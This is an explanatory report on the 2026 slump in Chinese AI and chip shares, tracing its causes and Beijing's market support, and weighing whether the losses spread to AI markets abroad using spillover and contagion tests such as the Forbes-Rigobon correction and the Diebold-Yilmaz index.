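# Did the Fall in China's AI Stocks in 2026 Spread to AI Markets Elsewhere?

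## What happened to China's AI stocks, and what did The Week ask?

Between the end of June and late October 2026, shares in Chinese artificial-intelligence and chip companies lost about 40% of their value. The fall ended a rally that had been larger than those in the West or elsewhere in Asia, while American companies were still investing heavily in AI. Journalists soon began writing about the bursting of China's AI bubble. In *Why China’s AI bubble is bursting*, an explainer published on 6 November in the news magazine The Week, Schwartz (2026) asked whether the upheaval would affect AI markets elsewhere.

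### The market and its terms

A stock index combines the prices of a chosen group of shares into one number. The STAR50 is the usual gauge of China's AI companies. It covers 50 of the largest companies on the STAR market, the Shanghai exchange's technology board, and is dominated by chip and AI companies. The STAR market opened in June 2019 to support high-technology companies, according to Xinhua's *Chine : l'indice composite STAR bondit de 12%* (2026). The broader CSI 300 covers 300 of the largest companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, including banks and consumer-goods makers.

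Chinese companies' shares are called A-shares if they trade on the mainland and H-shares if they trade in Hong Kong. A trading link called Stock Connect lets investors in Hong Kong and abroad buy mainland shares, and mainland investors buy Hong Kong ones. Traders call a drop of at least 10% from a recent high a correction, and a drop of at least 20% a bear market.

A bubble is harder to identify. Here it means that AI-related shares cost far more than the companies' likely profits can support, and nobody can observe likely profits. A steep fall does not prove there was a bubble, because shares also fall when a sound company's prospects worsen. The argument that China had one rests partly on how high prices were. At its peak, the STAR50 traded at nearly 250 times its companies' profits over the past year, according to a Reuters analysis published in The Straits Times as *In China, the AI bubble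 has already burst* (2026). Dong Baozhen, a fund manager in Beijing, told Reuters that the market had become a "speculative crazy bull". Others in the business saw bargains after the fall. Goldman Sachs recommended dozens of Chinese AI stocks in October, and a strategist at BNP Paribas Securities thought careful buyers could find opportunities.

### The rise and fall of the STAR50

The rally was fast and narrow. The STAR50 rose about 75% from April to June after a weak first quarter, ending the half-year 64% higher. The Shanghai Composite, which tracks the whole Shanghai exchange, gained 3.16% in the same six months. 黄 (2026), in *A股上半年收官！沪指涨3.16%，科创50涨近64%*, attributed the pattern to the boom in AI computing, the replacement of foreign technology with Chinese products and an upswing in chip-making equipment. An index of chip-equipment makers rose 162% in the half-year. Cambricon, which designs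 AI chips, passed 1 trillion yuan (nearly $150 billion) in market value on 30 June.

Most mainland shares missed the boom. The median share lost about 14% in the first half of 2026, while more than 100 at least tripled, according to 东方财富网's *A股半年收官！科创50指数半年大涨超64% 科技股一骑绝尘* (2026).

On 24 June the STAR50 closed at 1,989.43, a record at the time, according to 中金在线's *科创50指数涨近4%再创历史新高 半导体板块大涨* (2026). Over the next four trading days it rose another 11% to 2,207.86, by the figures in 第一财经's *今日股市0630丨科创50指数半年大涨超60%* (2026). The index then lost 2.48% on 1 July, according to 金融界's *A股收评：沪指全天冲高回落，科创50指数跌2.48％* (2026), and 7.7% on 2 July, according to 第一财经's *收盘｜科创50指数跌7.7% 半导体、算力硬件产业链大幅回调* (2026). Those two days of losses returned it to its 24 June level.

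Accounts differ on whether the peak came in June or July. These figures show that the STAR50's highest close was on 30 June, so the decline began on 1 July. Individual companies' shares peaked on different dates, some of them weeks apart.

More than half of the 40% fall that Reuters reported in October happened in the first three weeks. On the morning of 21 July the STAR50 stood at 1,770.13 after a gain of 3%, according to 每日经济新闻's *科创50指数涨幅扩大至3%* (2026), so it had closed at about 1,720 the day before. That was 22% below the peak, which put the index in a bear market.

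The decline continued more slowly through the late summer and autumn. The STAR Composite, a separate index covering the whole technology board, fell another 19% between 27 July and 20 October, based on closing levels in Xinhua's *Chinese shares close higher Monday* (2026) and *Chinese shares close mixed Tuesday* (2026). The CSI 300, which tracks the broad market, entered a bear market on 22 October, about 20% below its June high and about three months after the STAR50 did.

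### Why November?

China's AI stocks had begun to fall four months before The Week's article of 6 November, so the label "November" burst is late. Reuters had written on 26 October that the bubble had already burst, and three days later CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) posed this as a question.

A second slide came in November, too late for any of these articles to include. The STAR50 closed at about 1,170 on 26 November, 47% below its peak. The closing level is calculated from EconoTimes' *China Growth Shares Advance as Shanghai Composite Moves Above 3,600* (2026), which reported the index up 4.43% at 1,221.79 at midday on 27 November. Xinhua's *China's key stock indexes surge across the board* (2026) reported that the gain grew to more than 12% that afternoon and that all the main mainland indexes jumped too.

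That same day, Premier Li Qiang called on the "national team", a group of state-backed investors, to do more to steady the market, according to RYT9's *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นจีน*. The rebound lasted into the following week. On 2 December the STAR50 closed at 1,397.74, according to 中金在线's *科创50指数收盘涨近2% 华为昇腾概念股掀涨停潮* (2026). It had risen 19% in four trading days but was still 37% below its June peak. The index fell more than 1% on 3 December, according to 中金在线's *收评：科创50指数跌超1% 化工、网络安全概念活跃* (2026). On 4 December several large technology shares fell sharply as the lift from state support faded, RYT9 reported.

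The table compares how far the STAR50 and other indexes were below their 30 June closes. ChiNext is the Shenzhen exchange's board for growth companies, and the Shenzhen Component tracks large companies across that exchange. For late October, the table uses Reuters' figure for the STAR50 and the 20 October closing levels for the others.

| Index | Close on 30 June | Late October | 26 November | 2 December |
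|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR50 | 2,207.86 | about −40% | −47% | −37% |
| ChiNext | 4,342.71 | −37% | −50% | −43% |
| Shenzhen Component | 16,205.56 | −27% | −38% | −32% |
| Shanghai Composite | 4,094.40 | −9% | −15% | −10% |

The Shanghai Composite had barely risen during the rally, and it fell far less afterwards. ChiNext did at least as badly as the STAR50. The slump was therefore mainly in technology stocks, though by late November it had also affected the rest of the market.

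### Who lost, and how much

Reuters put the loss in market value at about $480 billion by late October, alongside the 40% drop in the STAR50. The press also reported a loss of $2.4 trillion. Only the $480 billion figure measures the AI slump, because the larger one covers mainland shares in every industry and counts from May, weeks before the STAR50 stopped rising.

Some of the steepest losses were in shares that small investors had rushed to buy. Moore Threads and MetaX, which design chips that run AI models, had jumped by 400% and 700% on their market debuts in 2025. Both lost half their value between July and late October. Small investors bid for 8,000 times the shares that were on offer to them in Unitree, a robot maker. Its shares began trading in August and had halved in value by the time Reuters wrote. CXMT, which makes memory chips, lost more than a quarter of its value in a month.

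Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink fell even further, by roughly 60% from their highs in June and July. Both make optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light to link machines in a data centre. They trade on ChiNext, so the STAR50 does not reflect their losses. On 4 December, Innolight dropped another 9% and Eoptolink another 8%.

Few Chinese investors could have avoided the fall in AI stocks. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI companies made up 42% of the combined value of A-shares and H-shares, and 57% of the value of shares traded. Relative to their size, AI shares were traded nearly twice as heavily as the rest of the market. Goldman's category is far broader than the 50 companies in the STAR50, so the 42% and the $480 billion describe different groups and can't be compared directly.

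Chen Wensheng, a small-business owner in the southern province of Hainan, told Reuters that apparent official support for companies such as Unitree had encouraged him to buy shares. State-backed funds had invested in Unitree. He and his friends now held their shares at a loss. Reuters found no single trigger for the selling, and traders named several reasons, including high prices and possible foreign bans on Chinese equipment.

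### The question in The Week

In its short search-engine description of Schwartz's explainer, The Week mentioned billions in losses and asked, "Will the change affect the rest of the world’s AI markets?" The article drew on a Reuters report for the size of the fall and a warning that the crash was an "ill omen for wobbly world markets", and on a Financial Times report for an argument about business models.

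That argument starts from how AI companies earn money. Western companies have mostly charged for access to models they keep private. Chinese labs are more willing to give a model away and charge for the computing power to run it. These open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and use, have led to intense price competition on both sides of the Pacific. If prices keep falling, revenue may not cover the investment needed for increasingly powerful models. On this view, Chinese "AI exuberance" may already have ended.

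When Reuters wrote of an omen, America's Nasdaq index was only 6% below its record, so the word was a forecast. It could have meant that losses in China would drag down other markets, or only that other markets would later face the same trouble as China. The Financial Times argument doesn't depend on either reading. If cheap models reduce revenue in both America and China, AI shares in both countries could fall for that reason, without the fall in one market causing the fall in the other.

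Any of three claims could therefore justify answering yes to The Week's question. China's fall may have caused losses elsewhere, which economists call a spillover. The same events may have lowered prices in China and abroad, which they call a common shock. Or China's fall may have been an early sign of trouble elsewhere, whatever its cause. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. If two markets fall in the same week, for instance, a common shock could explain it as well as a spillover could. The analysts CNA consulted in late October thought the downturn did not necessarily mean trouble for the global market or for China's own AI ambitions.

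"AI markets" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the prices of AI shares or the trade in chips, data-centre parts and access to models. These may not move together. For example, a Chinese lab whose shares have collapsed may cut its prices to win customers abroad, and a foreign rival would then lose business even if its own shares had not fallen.

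## Why did Chinese AI stocks fall, and which causes were China's own?

Reuters found no single trigger for the fall, so any explanation has to combine several causes. Some began in China, such as speculation by small investors and a new tax on offshore wealth. Others, such as doubts about the return on AI spending, affected AI shares everywhere. The distinction matters for The Week's question because only losses that begin in China can spread from there.

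A few causes are hard to classify. Washington's moves towards banning Chinese equipment from data centres, for instance, came from abroad but mainly hurt Chinese suppliers.

### Small investors and official encouragement

Over the past two years, state-backed funds have put money into Chinese chipmakers, robot makers and AI labs. D'Silva (2026) argued in *Has China's AI bubble already burst?* that small investors, who dominate trading in China, took this money as official approval of the companies. Buyers who rely on such approval can push a share price far above what the company's profits justify. The price then depends on more of these buyers arriving, and when they stop coming, it can fall a long way before investors who look at profits are willing to buy.

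Expensive shares also fall further on disappointing news. In its first results after listing, Unitree reported that net profit fell 17% as its research and development costs doubled. The drop in profit may have helped halve its share price.

The STAR50's earnings multiple, the price investors pay for each yuan of its companies' profits over the past year, fits this account. The multiple fell by 60%, from nearly 250 to about 100, while the index fell by 40%, according to figures in The Straits Times. Those profits must therefore have risen by roughly half, unless changes in the index's membership explain the gap. Even after the fall, the index was more than three times as expensive as America's Nasdaq 100, which had a multiple of 30.

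Leo Wang, a partner at the Beijing firm Qianchuang Capital, told Reuters that overemphasis on the weight of technology companies in the main indexes had distorted investment. Funds that track an index divide new money according to each company's weight. As technology companies' weights grew, more savings went into shares that were already expensive, and withdrawals hit those same shares hardest.

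### Brakes on the rally

Beijing wanted a "slow bull", a steady rise in share prices that would draw savers into funding the AI boom. Officials therefore tried to restrain the rally they had encouraged. State-backed investors sold when prices rose, which increased the supply of shares.

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares and usually track an index, provide some evidence of the scale of the selling. Cailian Press's *稳市的国家队都买了啥？* (2026) followed 21 ETFs in which state investors and other large institutions had big holdings. These funds took in 671 billion yuan (about $100 billion) between the start of October and 27 November but still showed a net outflow for the year, so their net outflows between January and September must have exceeded 671 billion yuan. Other investors use these funds too, so the state may not have made every sale.

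Sales of this kind slow a rising market, but they are a weaker explanation for a fall unless they convinced other investors that official support had ended.

To calm the market, the authorities also cracked down on buying shares with borrowed money and on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Limits on borrowing remove some buyers and can force other investors to sell shares to repay loans. With fewer high-frequency traders, the market may have fewer offers to buy, so each large sale lowers the price more. Reuters gave no figures for either effect.

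### Tax bills and new listings

In late July, Beijing gave wealthy Chinese until 22 October to declare income from offshore trusts and set a 20% tax on it. Some sold shares to pay it, according to AsiaOne's *China's super-rich scramble to exit offshore trusts, raise cash as taxman knocks* (2026). One technology billionaire's family office was selling about half its share portfolio. One lawyer said clients could not offset losses on shares against the tax.

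This can explain at most part of the fall, because the STAR50 had entered a bear market by 20 July, before Beijing set the deadline. The largest bills also went to founders of companies listed in Hong Kong and the United States, and their share sales would affect those markets first.

Morgan Stanley doubted that the deadline itself forced many sales. In a report described in 信報's *「國家隊」上周1287億掃入ETF 規模年半最大*, the bank reasoned that anyone who needed to sell had probably done so well before October. Other investors may have misunderstood the rules and expected panic selling, and that fear could have lowered prices even if the panic selling never happened.

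New listings can lower the prices of existing shares because some investors sell what they own to buy the new shares. The rush for Unitree's shares showed how much demand a popular listing could attract, but there is little evidence that listings caused the slump. Neither Morgan Stanley nor the traders who spoke to Reuters named them as a cause. Hong Hao, chief investment officer of Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong, instead expected the slump to stop many companies from listing.

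### A weak economy and fear of a price war

Shares lose value when investors expect lower profits. Year-on-year growth in China's industrial profits slowed from 11.2% in July to 4.2% in August, according to China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026). Weak demand at home and too many factories made it hard for companies to raise prices. Hoje Macau's *Mobilizados fundos estatais para travar descida de mercado bolsista* (2026) reports that by the end of October investors had also lost hope of large new government spending.

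China's slow growth probably made investors more nervous, but it probably wasn't the main reason they sold AI shares. A weak economy should hurt banks and consumer-goods makers at least as much as chip designers, yet the broad Shanghai Composite fell far less than the STAR50. High-technology manufacturing was also doing better than most of the economy.

The fear of a price war applies more directly to AI suppliers. Wang Zhuo, a fund manager in Shanghai, told Reuters that chipmakers and other AI suppliers would end up in a price war, as other Chinese manufacturers had. D'Silva compared them with China's solar and electric-car industries, where subsidies had drawn in too many companies making similar products. Producers in a price war earn little from growing demand because the benefit goes to their customers. Share prices can fall on this expectation long before any company cuts its prices.

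### Causes that China shared with other markets

AI shares everywhere depend on customers eventually paying enough to cover the cost of data centres. According to D'Silva, chipmakers and the companies that run the largest cloud data centres had built up $3.7 trillion in debt and lease commitments. In late October Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value as investors worried about how its AI spending was affecting its cash flow. If such companies spend less, Chinese firms that supply data centres can lose orders.

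Mainland investors had already reacted to this kind of worry in mid-September, when concerns about the pace of AI development worldwide set off selling of Chinese technology shares, according to China Economic Review. 李 (2026), in *10月初以来股票型ETF净申购近8000亿元，多只宽基蓝筹ETF净申购4000亿元*, reported a view in the market that violent swings in American and South Korean technology shares had repeatedly hurt Chinese ones. If so, some of the losses spread to China from abroad, the opposite direction from the one The Week asked about.

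Rising interest rates were another shared cause. When bonds pay more, investors also want a higher return from shares. If they want 8% a year, a profit of 100 yuan that arrives in *n* years is worth 100 ÷ 1.08ⁿ yuan today. The table shows how much that value falls if they want 9% instead.

| When the 100 yuan arrives | Value today at 8% | Value today at 9% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 92.59 | 91.74 | −0.9% |
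| In 10 years | 46.32 | 42.24 | −8.8% |
| In 20 years | 21.45 | 17.84 | −16.8% |

The STAR50 was especially exposed to this effect because it was priced at 250 times yearly profits. A company at that valuation whose profits never grew would need 250 years to earn back its share price, so buyers were paying almost entirely for growth they expected much later. The same rise in rates would do less damage to an index priced at 30 times profits. Chinese shares fell further than American ones, but that therefore doesn't prove the cause was Chinese.

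Global bond yields probably mattered less on the mainland than this arithmetic implies, since Chinese savers mostly compare shares with Chinese deposits and bonds. Expensive oil can also push share prices down, because it raises companies' costs and may lead central banks to raise interest rates to curb inflation. However, Reuters and Morgan Stanley did not list oil among the causes of China's fall.

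### The drop of 28 September

Domestic and shared causes acted together on 28 September. Investors had bought technology shares before a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, hoping for steadier relations. ChiNext rose 3.5% in the week to 21 September. The summit brought limited tariff relief and no breakthrough on wider trade and technology disputes.

On the following Monday, 28 September, the STAR50 fell 4.06%, ChiNext 4.53% and the CSI 300 2.22%. By then, ChiNext had lost more than it had gained before the summit. China Economic Review linked the sell-off to the summit and to rising global bond yields, which weighed on expensive technology shares. Slowing industrial profits in China also made investors more pessimistic.

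Hong Kong's stock market provides a rough test of whether bond yields were the main cause. If they were, shares there should have fallen too, because Hong Kong's currency is pegged to the US dollar and its interest rates therefore tend to follow American ones. But the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main index, rose 0.54% that day. This suggests that other causes mattered more on the mainland, although the Hang Seng contains fewer chip companies and so was less exposed to doubts about AI.

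### How Beijing supported the market

Beijing had already tried to steady the market in July. Zhang (2026), in *Why China's market rescue matters for a durable bull run*, wrote that Beijing acted to protect small investors and keep technology companies able to raise money. A larger campaign began in mid-October, when the "national team" of state-backed investors started buying ETFs, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by RYT9.

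The national team has no official list of members. Its main member is Central Huijin, part of China's sovereign wealth fund, according to Reuters' *What is China’s ‘national team’* (2026). The team does not publish its trades, so analysts estimate them from the money entering the ETFs it favours. Nine of these ETFs took in 128.7 billion yuan ($19 billion) in the week before 26 October, the most since April 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the team bought about $64 billion of ETFs in November, the most since its data began in 2024, according to 황 (2026), in *[ETF 특징주] 中 '국가대표팀' 11월 ETF 역대 최대 640억달러 매수*.

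The government also made it easier for others to buy. 中华网's *稳市的国家队都买了啥 重点增持ETF稳固市场* (2026) listed the main steps:

- On 2 November, officials announced another 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) under a scheme that lets brokers, fund managers and insurers swap assets with the central bank to obtain funds for buying shares. They also made permanent a programme of cheap loans for companies buying back their own shares, and cut its interest rate from 1.25% to 1%.
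- On 22 November, the stock exchanges loosened their rules on borrowing. An investor with 1 million yuan of collateral could now borrow 1.25 million to buy shares, up from 1 million. By one industry estimate, this could bring in almost 400 billion yuan ($60 billion). It also partly reversed the earlier effort to restrain leverage.
- On 27 November, the State Council, China's cabinet, strengthened Central Huijin's role as a fund that steadies the market. The central bank promised to lend it money if necessary.

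Despite weeks of heavy state buying, the STAR50 was lower on 26 November than in late October. The effect of the buying is hard to judge because the state bought most when prices were falling, and the losses might have been larger without it. According to Cailian Press, twelve ETFs with large Central Huijin holdings took in 219 billion yuan ($33 billion) on nine days in November when the Shanghai Composite fell.

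Events on 6 November suggest that support cushioned the market. America's Nasdaq had just fallen 5.6%, its worst day in 19 months. The Shanghai Composite lost only 1.1%, and the STAR50 fell as much as 5% before recovering part of the loss. International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026) credited bargain hunters and Beijing's measures.

The announcement of 27 November had a much clearer effect. The STAR50 closed 15.07% higher that day. The 21 ETFs that Cailian Press followed took in 39 billion yuan ($6 billion). 황 (2026), in *[ETF 특징주] 中 '국가대표팀' ETF에 사상 최대 900억위안 투입* reported that a similar group of funds had taken in more than twice as much a week earlier, a record of about 90 billion yuan. Most of the state's money was also going into funds that track the broad market, while technology shares gained the most. The promise of support seems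 to have moved AI shares more than the purchases did.

The effect was already fading by 4 December, when ChiNext fell 4.48%, according to 배 (2026), in *[중국증시 마감] 기술주 팔고 방어주로…촹예반 4.48% 급락, 백주∙은행株만 선방*. Tao Chuan, chief economist at Guolian Minsheng Securities, had warned that such support could lift expectations only temporarily. In Yicai Global's *China to Give Greater Role to State-Backed Funds to Steady Capital Market*, Tao called for policies to increase consumer spending and improve the outlook for company profits.

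State buying also makes Chinese share prices a poorer guide to what investors think of AI. From mid-October, a mainland index could hold steady on bad news because the government was buying. The purchases became harder to track on 30 November, when, according to 信報's *中國據報暫停發布部分ETF實時交易數據*, brokers and a data supplier lost access to real-time figures on money entering and leaving ETFs. The Shenzhen exchange now publishes its figures a trading day late.

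## How can a spillover be told from a shared fall?

A spillover and a common shock can look alike on a price chart. To tell them apart, economists check which market moved first, whether news about one market also moved the other, whether a third cause explains both falls, and whether the link between the markets became stronger than normal.

### Which market moved first?

A cause comes before its effect, but time zones make it easy to misread the order of events in China and the United States. The two markets never trade at the same time, because Shanghai closes at 3 p.m. Beijing time and New York opens six and a half hours later in summer and seven and a half in winter.

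Suppose bad news about AI spending comes out in New York on a Monday afternoon. American shares fall at once, but mainland Chinese shares can't respond until Tuesday morning in Shanghai, which is Monday night in New York. If American shares fall again on Tuesday, it will look from Tuesday's figures as if China fell first and America followed. Shanghai's losses on 6 November 2026, for instance, came hours after the Nasdaq plunged.

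Liu, Grith and colleagues (2026), in *A Bipartite Graph Approach to U.S.-China Cross-Market Return Forecasting*, used this time gap to study which market leads. They took share prices from 2014 to 2021 for 500 of the largest companies in each country and looked for pairs of shares in which one had recently tended to move before the other. They then used these pairs in ten machine-learning models to forecast each share's move from the open to the close of its next session. American returns helped considerably in forecasting Chinese ones, but Chinese returns were of limited use in forecasting American ones.

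This gives some reason to doubt that China's slump drove American shares. However, the data end before the AI boom, and a pattern from mostly ordinary trading days may not hold in a crash. American shares may also move first because much of the news that matters to technology companies comes out during American trading hours. Chinese investors would then be reacting to the same news, a common shock, rather than to the move in American shares.

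Evidence for a similar delay elsewhere in Asia is weak. *CrossAlpha* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used annual reports to match companies in similar businesses across the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong. When a Japanese company's American counterparts did well in one month, the Japanese company tended to do slightly better than others in the next. But the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was only 0.009, where 1 would be a perfect match. The effect was so small, and varied so much from month to month, that it could be chance.

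### News about one market

An event that directly affects only one country offers better evidence than the order of price movements. China's deadline for declaring income from offshore trusts may be an example, because it had little to do with demand for AI in other countries. If foreign AI shares had moved after such an event, with no other important news that day, a spillover would be the likely explanation.

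News from an AI company is harder to use. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, during the STAR50's first steep slide. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares closing prices on 15 and 17 July. Shares in two rival Chinese labs, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Alphabet fell 6.5%, the chipmaker Nvidia 4.6% and the Nasdaq 100 3.1%.

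A strong new model can reduce the expected profits of rivals in both China and the United States at once, so American shares could have fallen even if Zhipu's had not. These figures could therefore reflect either a shared shock or losses that spread from Chinese labs to American companies. Alibaba and Tencent, which run AI labs alongside many other businesses, lost only 0.7% and 1.3%. These small losses fit a fear of competition among labs better than a general sell-off of Chinese technology shares.

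Even the effect of Kimi K3's release is uncertain, because companies were reporting earnings in the same week, chip shares were falling more widely, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga did not try to separate these influences and warned against treating the price changes as effects of the release. The same caution applies to the comparison with January 2025, when Nvidia lost 17% after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model.

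### A third cause

A test for spillovers has to account for shared causes, such as rising interest rates and doubts about AI spending. The usual way is to add a measure of the shared cause to the statistical model and see what link between the markets remains. The IMF's *The Growing Importance of Financial Spillovers from Emerging Market Economies* (2016) used the VIX, an index of expected swings in American share prices that rises when investors are nervous. It chose the VIX partly because trouble in emerging markets did not seem to affect the index.

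Other IMF economists reached a different conclusion five months later. Mwase, N’Diaye and colleagues (2016), in *Spillovers from China*, found that a 2% fall in Chinese shares raised the VIX by about a quarter of a point. If they are right, controlling for the VIX removes part of the spillover from the estimate. But without that control, the estimate can include the effects of worldwide nervousness that did not come from China.

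If China's fall spread abroad through lost orders, shares of foreign AI companies that sell heavily to China should have fallen more than those of similar companies that don't. If doubts about AI spending caused the falls in China and abroad, the size of a company's Chinese business should matter much less.

Research on trade shocks gives some support for looking at industries in this way. *U.S. Economy and Global Stock Markets* (2025) estimated the average loss in the worst cases at 4.9–6.0% for the Nasdaq, 4.3–4.4% for South Korean shares and 2.1–2.3% for the Shanghai Composite. By these estimates, markets with many technology companies suffer heavily wherever they are. The exact sizes are doubtful, though, because the study estimated a loss of only about 0.3% for the S&P 500, and many of the same technology giants weigh heavily in both that index and the Nasdaq.

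### Did the link grow stronger?

Economists often reserve "contagion" for a link between markets that strengthens in a crisis. They usually measure the link by correlation, which is 1 when two markets always move in step, 0 when their movements have no linear relationship and −1 when they always move in opposite directions. If the correlation between Chinese and American AI shares rose after June 2026, that might look like contagion.

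A rise in correlation might also be a statistical illusion, as *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (Forbes and Rigobon, 2002) showed. Suppose American shares move by 0.3% for every 1% move in Chinese shares and also have daily ups and downs of their own. In calm months, their own movements dominate and the correlation is low. During a Chinese crash, the part that comes from China grows, so the correlation rises. The link is no stronger, because American shares still move by 0.3% for every 1% move in Chinese shares.

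Forbes and Rigobon corrected for this with a formula:

adjusted correlation = r ÷ √(1 + d(1 − r²))

Here *r* is the correlation during the crisis, and *d* is the proportional rise in the variance of returns in the source market, where the trouble began. Variance measures how widely returns swing around their average. If it triples, *d* is 2.

Take an invented example in which *r* is 0.6 and *d* is 2:

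- 1 − r² = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64
- 1 + 2 × 0.64 = 2.28, and the square root of 2.28 is about 1.51
- 0.6 ÷ 1.51 = about 0.40

If the correlation in calm times was also 0.40, there was no contagion. Losses may still have spread from one market to the other through a link of normal strength, so a finding of "no contagion" doesn't rule out a spillover.

The formula comes from dividing the second market's variance into a part that the source market explains and a remainder. The ratio of the explained part to the remainder is r² ÷ (1 − r²), or 0.5625 during the crisis in the example. The crisis tripled the explained part but did not change the remainder, so the ratio in calm times must have been a third as large, 0.1875, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.40.

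The correction can reverse a study's conclusion. Forbes and Rigobon examined the month after Hong Kong's October 1997 crash in a 1999 working paper, an earlier version of their article. Without the correction, Hong Kong's average correlation with 27 other markets appeared to rise from 0.20 to 0.53, and 15 of those markets showed contagion. After the correction, the average rose only from 0.22 to 0.32, and only Italy still showed contagion. They averaged returns over two days to account for time zones, which captures late reactions but makes it harder to tell which market moved first.

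### Why the correction is unreliable here

The formula assumes that no unmeasured shock hits both markets and that the second market does not affect the source. Neither assumption is reliable for AI shares in 2026. Doubts about AI spending affected both China and the United States, and some Chinese investors blamed swings in American technology shares for their own losses.

Another invented example shows how a common shock can make the test give a false result. Suppose neither market affects the other, and investors' worldwide mood about AI accounts for half the variance in each. Their correlation is 0.50. In a crisis, the variance due to mood triples while everything else stays the same. The correlation rises to 0.75 and each market's variance doubles, so *d* is 1 and the formula gives 0.63. Because 0.63 is higher than 0.50, the test indicates contagion, even though there was no spillover,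 let alone contagion.

Forbes and Rigobon added interest rates to their model as a rough control for shared shocks, and preliminary work suggested that violations of the assumptions changed little in the crises they studied. This is less reassuring for 2026, because a worldwide reassessment of AI is one of the main rival explanations and interest rates would capture little of it.

The correction can also err in the other direction, by hiding contagion. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia (2005), in *'Some Contagion, some Interdependence'*, argued that the finding of no contagion depended on unrealistic assumptions about country-specific shocks. Part of the extra turbulence in Hong Kong may have been purely local, and treating all of it as turbulence that could spread abroad makes the correction too large. Standard tests found no contagion in 16 of the 17 countries they studied, whereas their method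 found it in at least five.

Contagion is also hard to detect in a short crisis because there are few days of data, as *Testing for contagion using correlations* (2001) pointed out. In the Hong Kong study, South Korea's corrected correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.38 but did not count as contagion, because an estimate from a single month was so uncertain. China's slump lasted longer, but state buying from mid-October may have muted Chinese reactions to foreign news, which would make the measured link weaker than the real one.

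Rigobon later concluded that no single technique solves all these problems. Rigobon's *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (2016) recommends using changes in volatility to measure spillovers. When Chinese shocks are unusually large and American ones are ordinary, most of the joint movement shows how America responds to China, and the reverse is true when American shocks are unusually large. Comparing such periods can separate the two effects, provided that their strength stays constant, so the method is a poor fit if the link itself may have changed during the crisis.

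### The Diebold-Yilmaz index

Another common method measures how much of the unexpected movement in each market is associated with surprises in the others. Its inventors explain it in *On the Past, Present, and Future of the Diebold-Yilmaz Approach* (Diebold and Yilmaz, 2022). It works in five steps:

1. Build a model that forecasts each market's returns from recent returns in all the markets.
2. Forecast several days ahead and calculate the variance of the errors.
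3. Divide each market's error variance into shares associated with surprises at home and in each other market.
4. Average the shares that come from other markets. This is the total spillover index.
5. Repeat the calculation over a moving window of time to see whether the index rises.

The table gives an invented result for two markets.

| Forecast errors in | Share from Chinese surprises | Share from American surprises |
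|---|---|---|
| China | 80% | 20% |
| United States | 5% | 95% |

The total index is the average of 20% and 5%, or 12.5%. America sends 20% and receives 5%, so it is a net sender by 15 percentage points.

The spillover index describes links between markets but does not establish what caused them. If the same news surprises investors in both markets, the calculation attributes part of each market's movement to the other. Diebold and Yilmaz designed the index to make few assumptions about causes, and they came to prefer the more neutral word "connectedness" to "spillover".

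*Telling coordination from coincidence* (2026) tested the index on simulated markets where the right answer was known. When shocks hit several markets at once, the index was 44–46%, compared with 0.7% for unrelated markets. When turbulence in one market caused later turbulence in another, it was only 0.6%. The researchers were testing a rival measure, and they calculated the index from daily price changes instead of the price ranges within each day that its inventors had used, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, a high reading for Chinese and American AI shares would be weak evidence of a spillover.

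### The crash of 2015 and early 2016

China's last major stock-market crash, in 2015, is a precedent. Shanghai's shares peaked in June and lost about a third of their value within a month, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Western investors mostly saw this as a local problem. On 11 August, China changed its exchange-rate system and the yuan fell sharply.

On 24 August 2015, Chinese shares fell 8.5% (Cendrowski, 2015, *China's 'Black Monday' as stock market slides 8.5%*). Hours later, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell more than 1,000 points, or about 6%, soon after opening (Johnson, 2015, *China's Economic Woes Jolt Global Stock Markets*). Markets elsewhere also plunged. On the first trading day of 2016, another steep fall in China triggered an automatic halt in trading, and foreign markets fell again that month.

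The order of events on 24 August 2015 fits a spillover, but the cause may have been China's economy rather than its stock market. Smith (2015), in *How can China hurt you?*, asked why foreign investors had suddenly begun to follow a market they had ignored for weeks. The most likely answer was that they cared about Chinese growth and had lost confidence in it. Commodity prices also hit new lows, and The Express Tribune's *Black Monday* (2015) linked the losses to fears that China would buy fewer raw materials.

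Later research mostly supports this reading. Mwase and colleagues estimated that Chinese financial markets accounted for about 1.5% of average volatility in foreign markets, roughly a fifth of the American share. They attributed only about 2 points of the VIX's 27-point rise in late August 2015 to the fall in Chinese shares. News about China's economy had larger effects than shocks in its financial markets, and countries that traded heavily with China suffered most. Bad news had more effect abroad than good news, and very large falls in Chinese shares had disproportionately large effects.

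In *Volatility spillovers during the Chinese stock market crisis*, Chen, Tarzia and colleagues (2022) studied four markets in the Asia-Pacific region and three global ones. They found that turbulence in A-shares spread mainly within the region. The national team also bought shares in that crash, but the study found no short-run effect on these spillovers.

Some IMF research gave China a larger role. A working paper described in Portfolio Adviser's *Study* found that China's influence jumped massively in the second half of 2015 and classed emerging markets as sources of shocks for advanced ones. Both sets of findings can be true if China's influence rose quickly from a low level. In the IMF's April 2016 report, which covered 33 stock markets, spillovers from A-shares were still smaller than those from Brazil or Mexico, probably because China's market was less open to foreign investors. The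 IMF expected China's spillovers to grow considerably within a few years, so the small effects measured in 2015 may understate the effects a Chinese crash could have in 2026.

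## In what order did the Chinese and global sell-offs come?

Shares elsewhere fell both before and after China's AI shares did in 2026. South Korean chip shares plunged three times in June before China's STAR50 index peaked on the 30th. In July, chip shares fell in China, South Korea and the United States together. America's Nasdaq Composite index did not peak until 6 October, and American events triggered its steepest falls after that.

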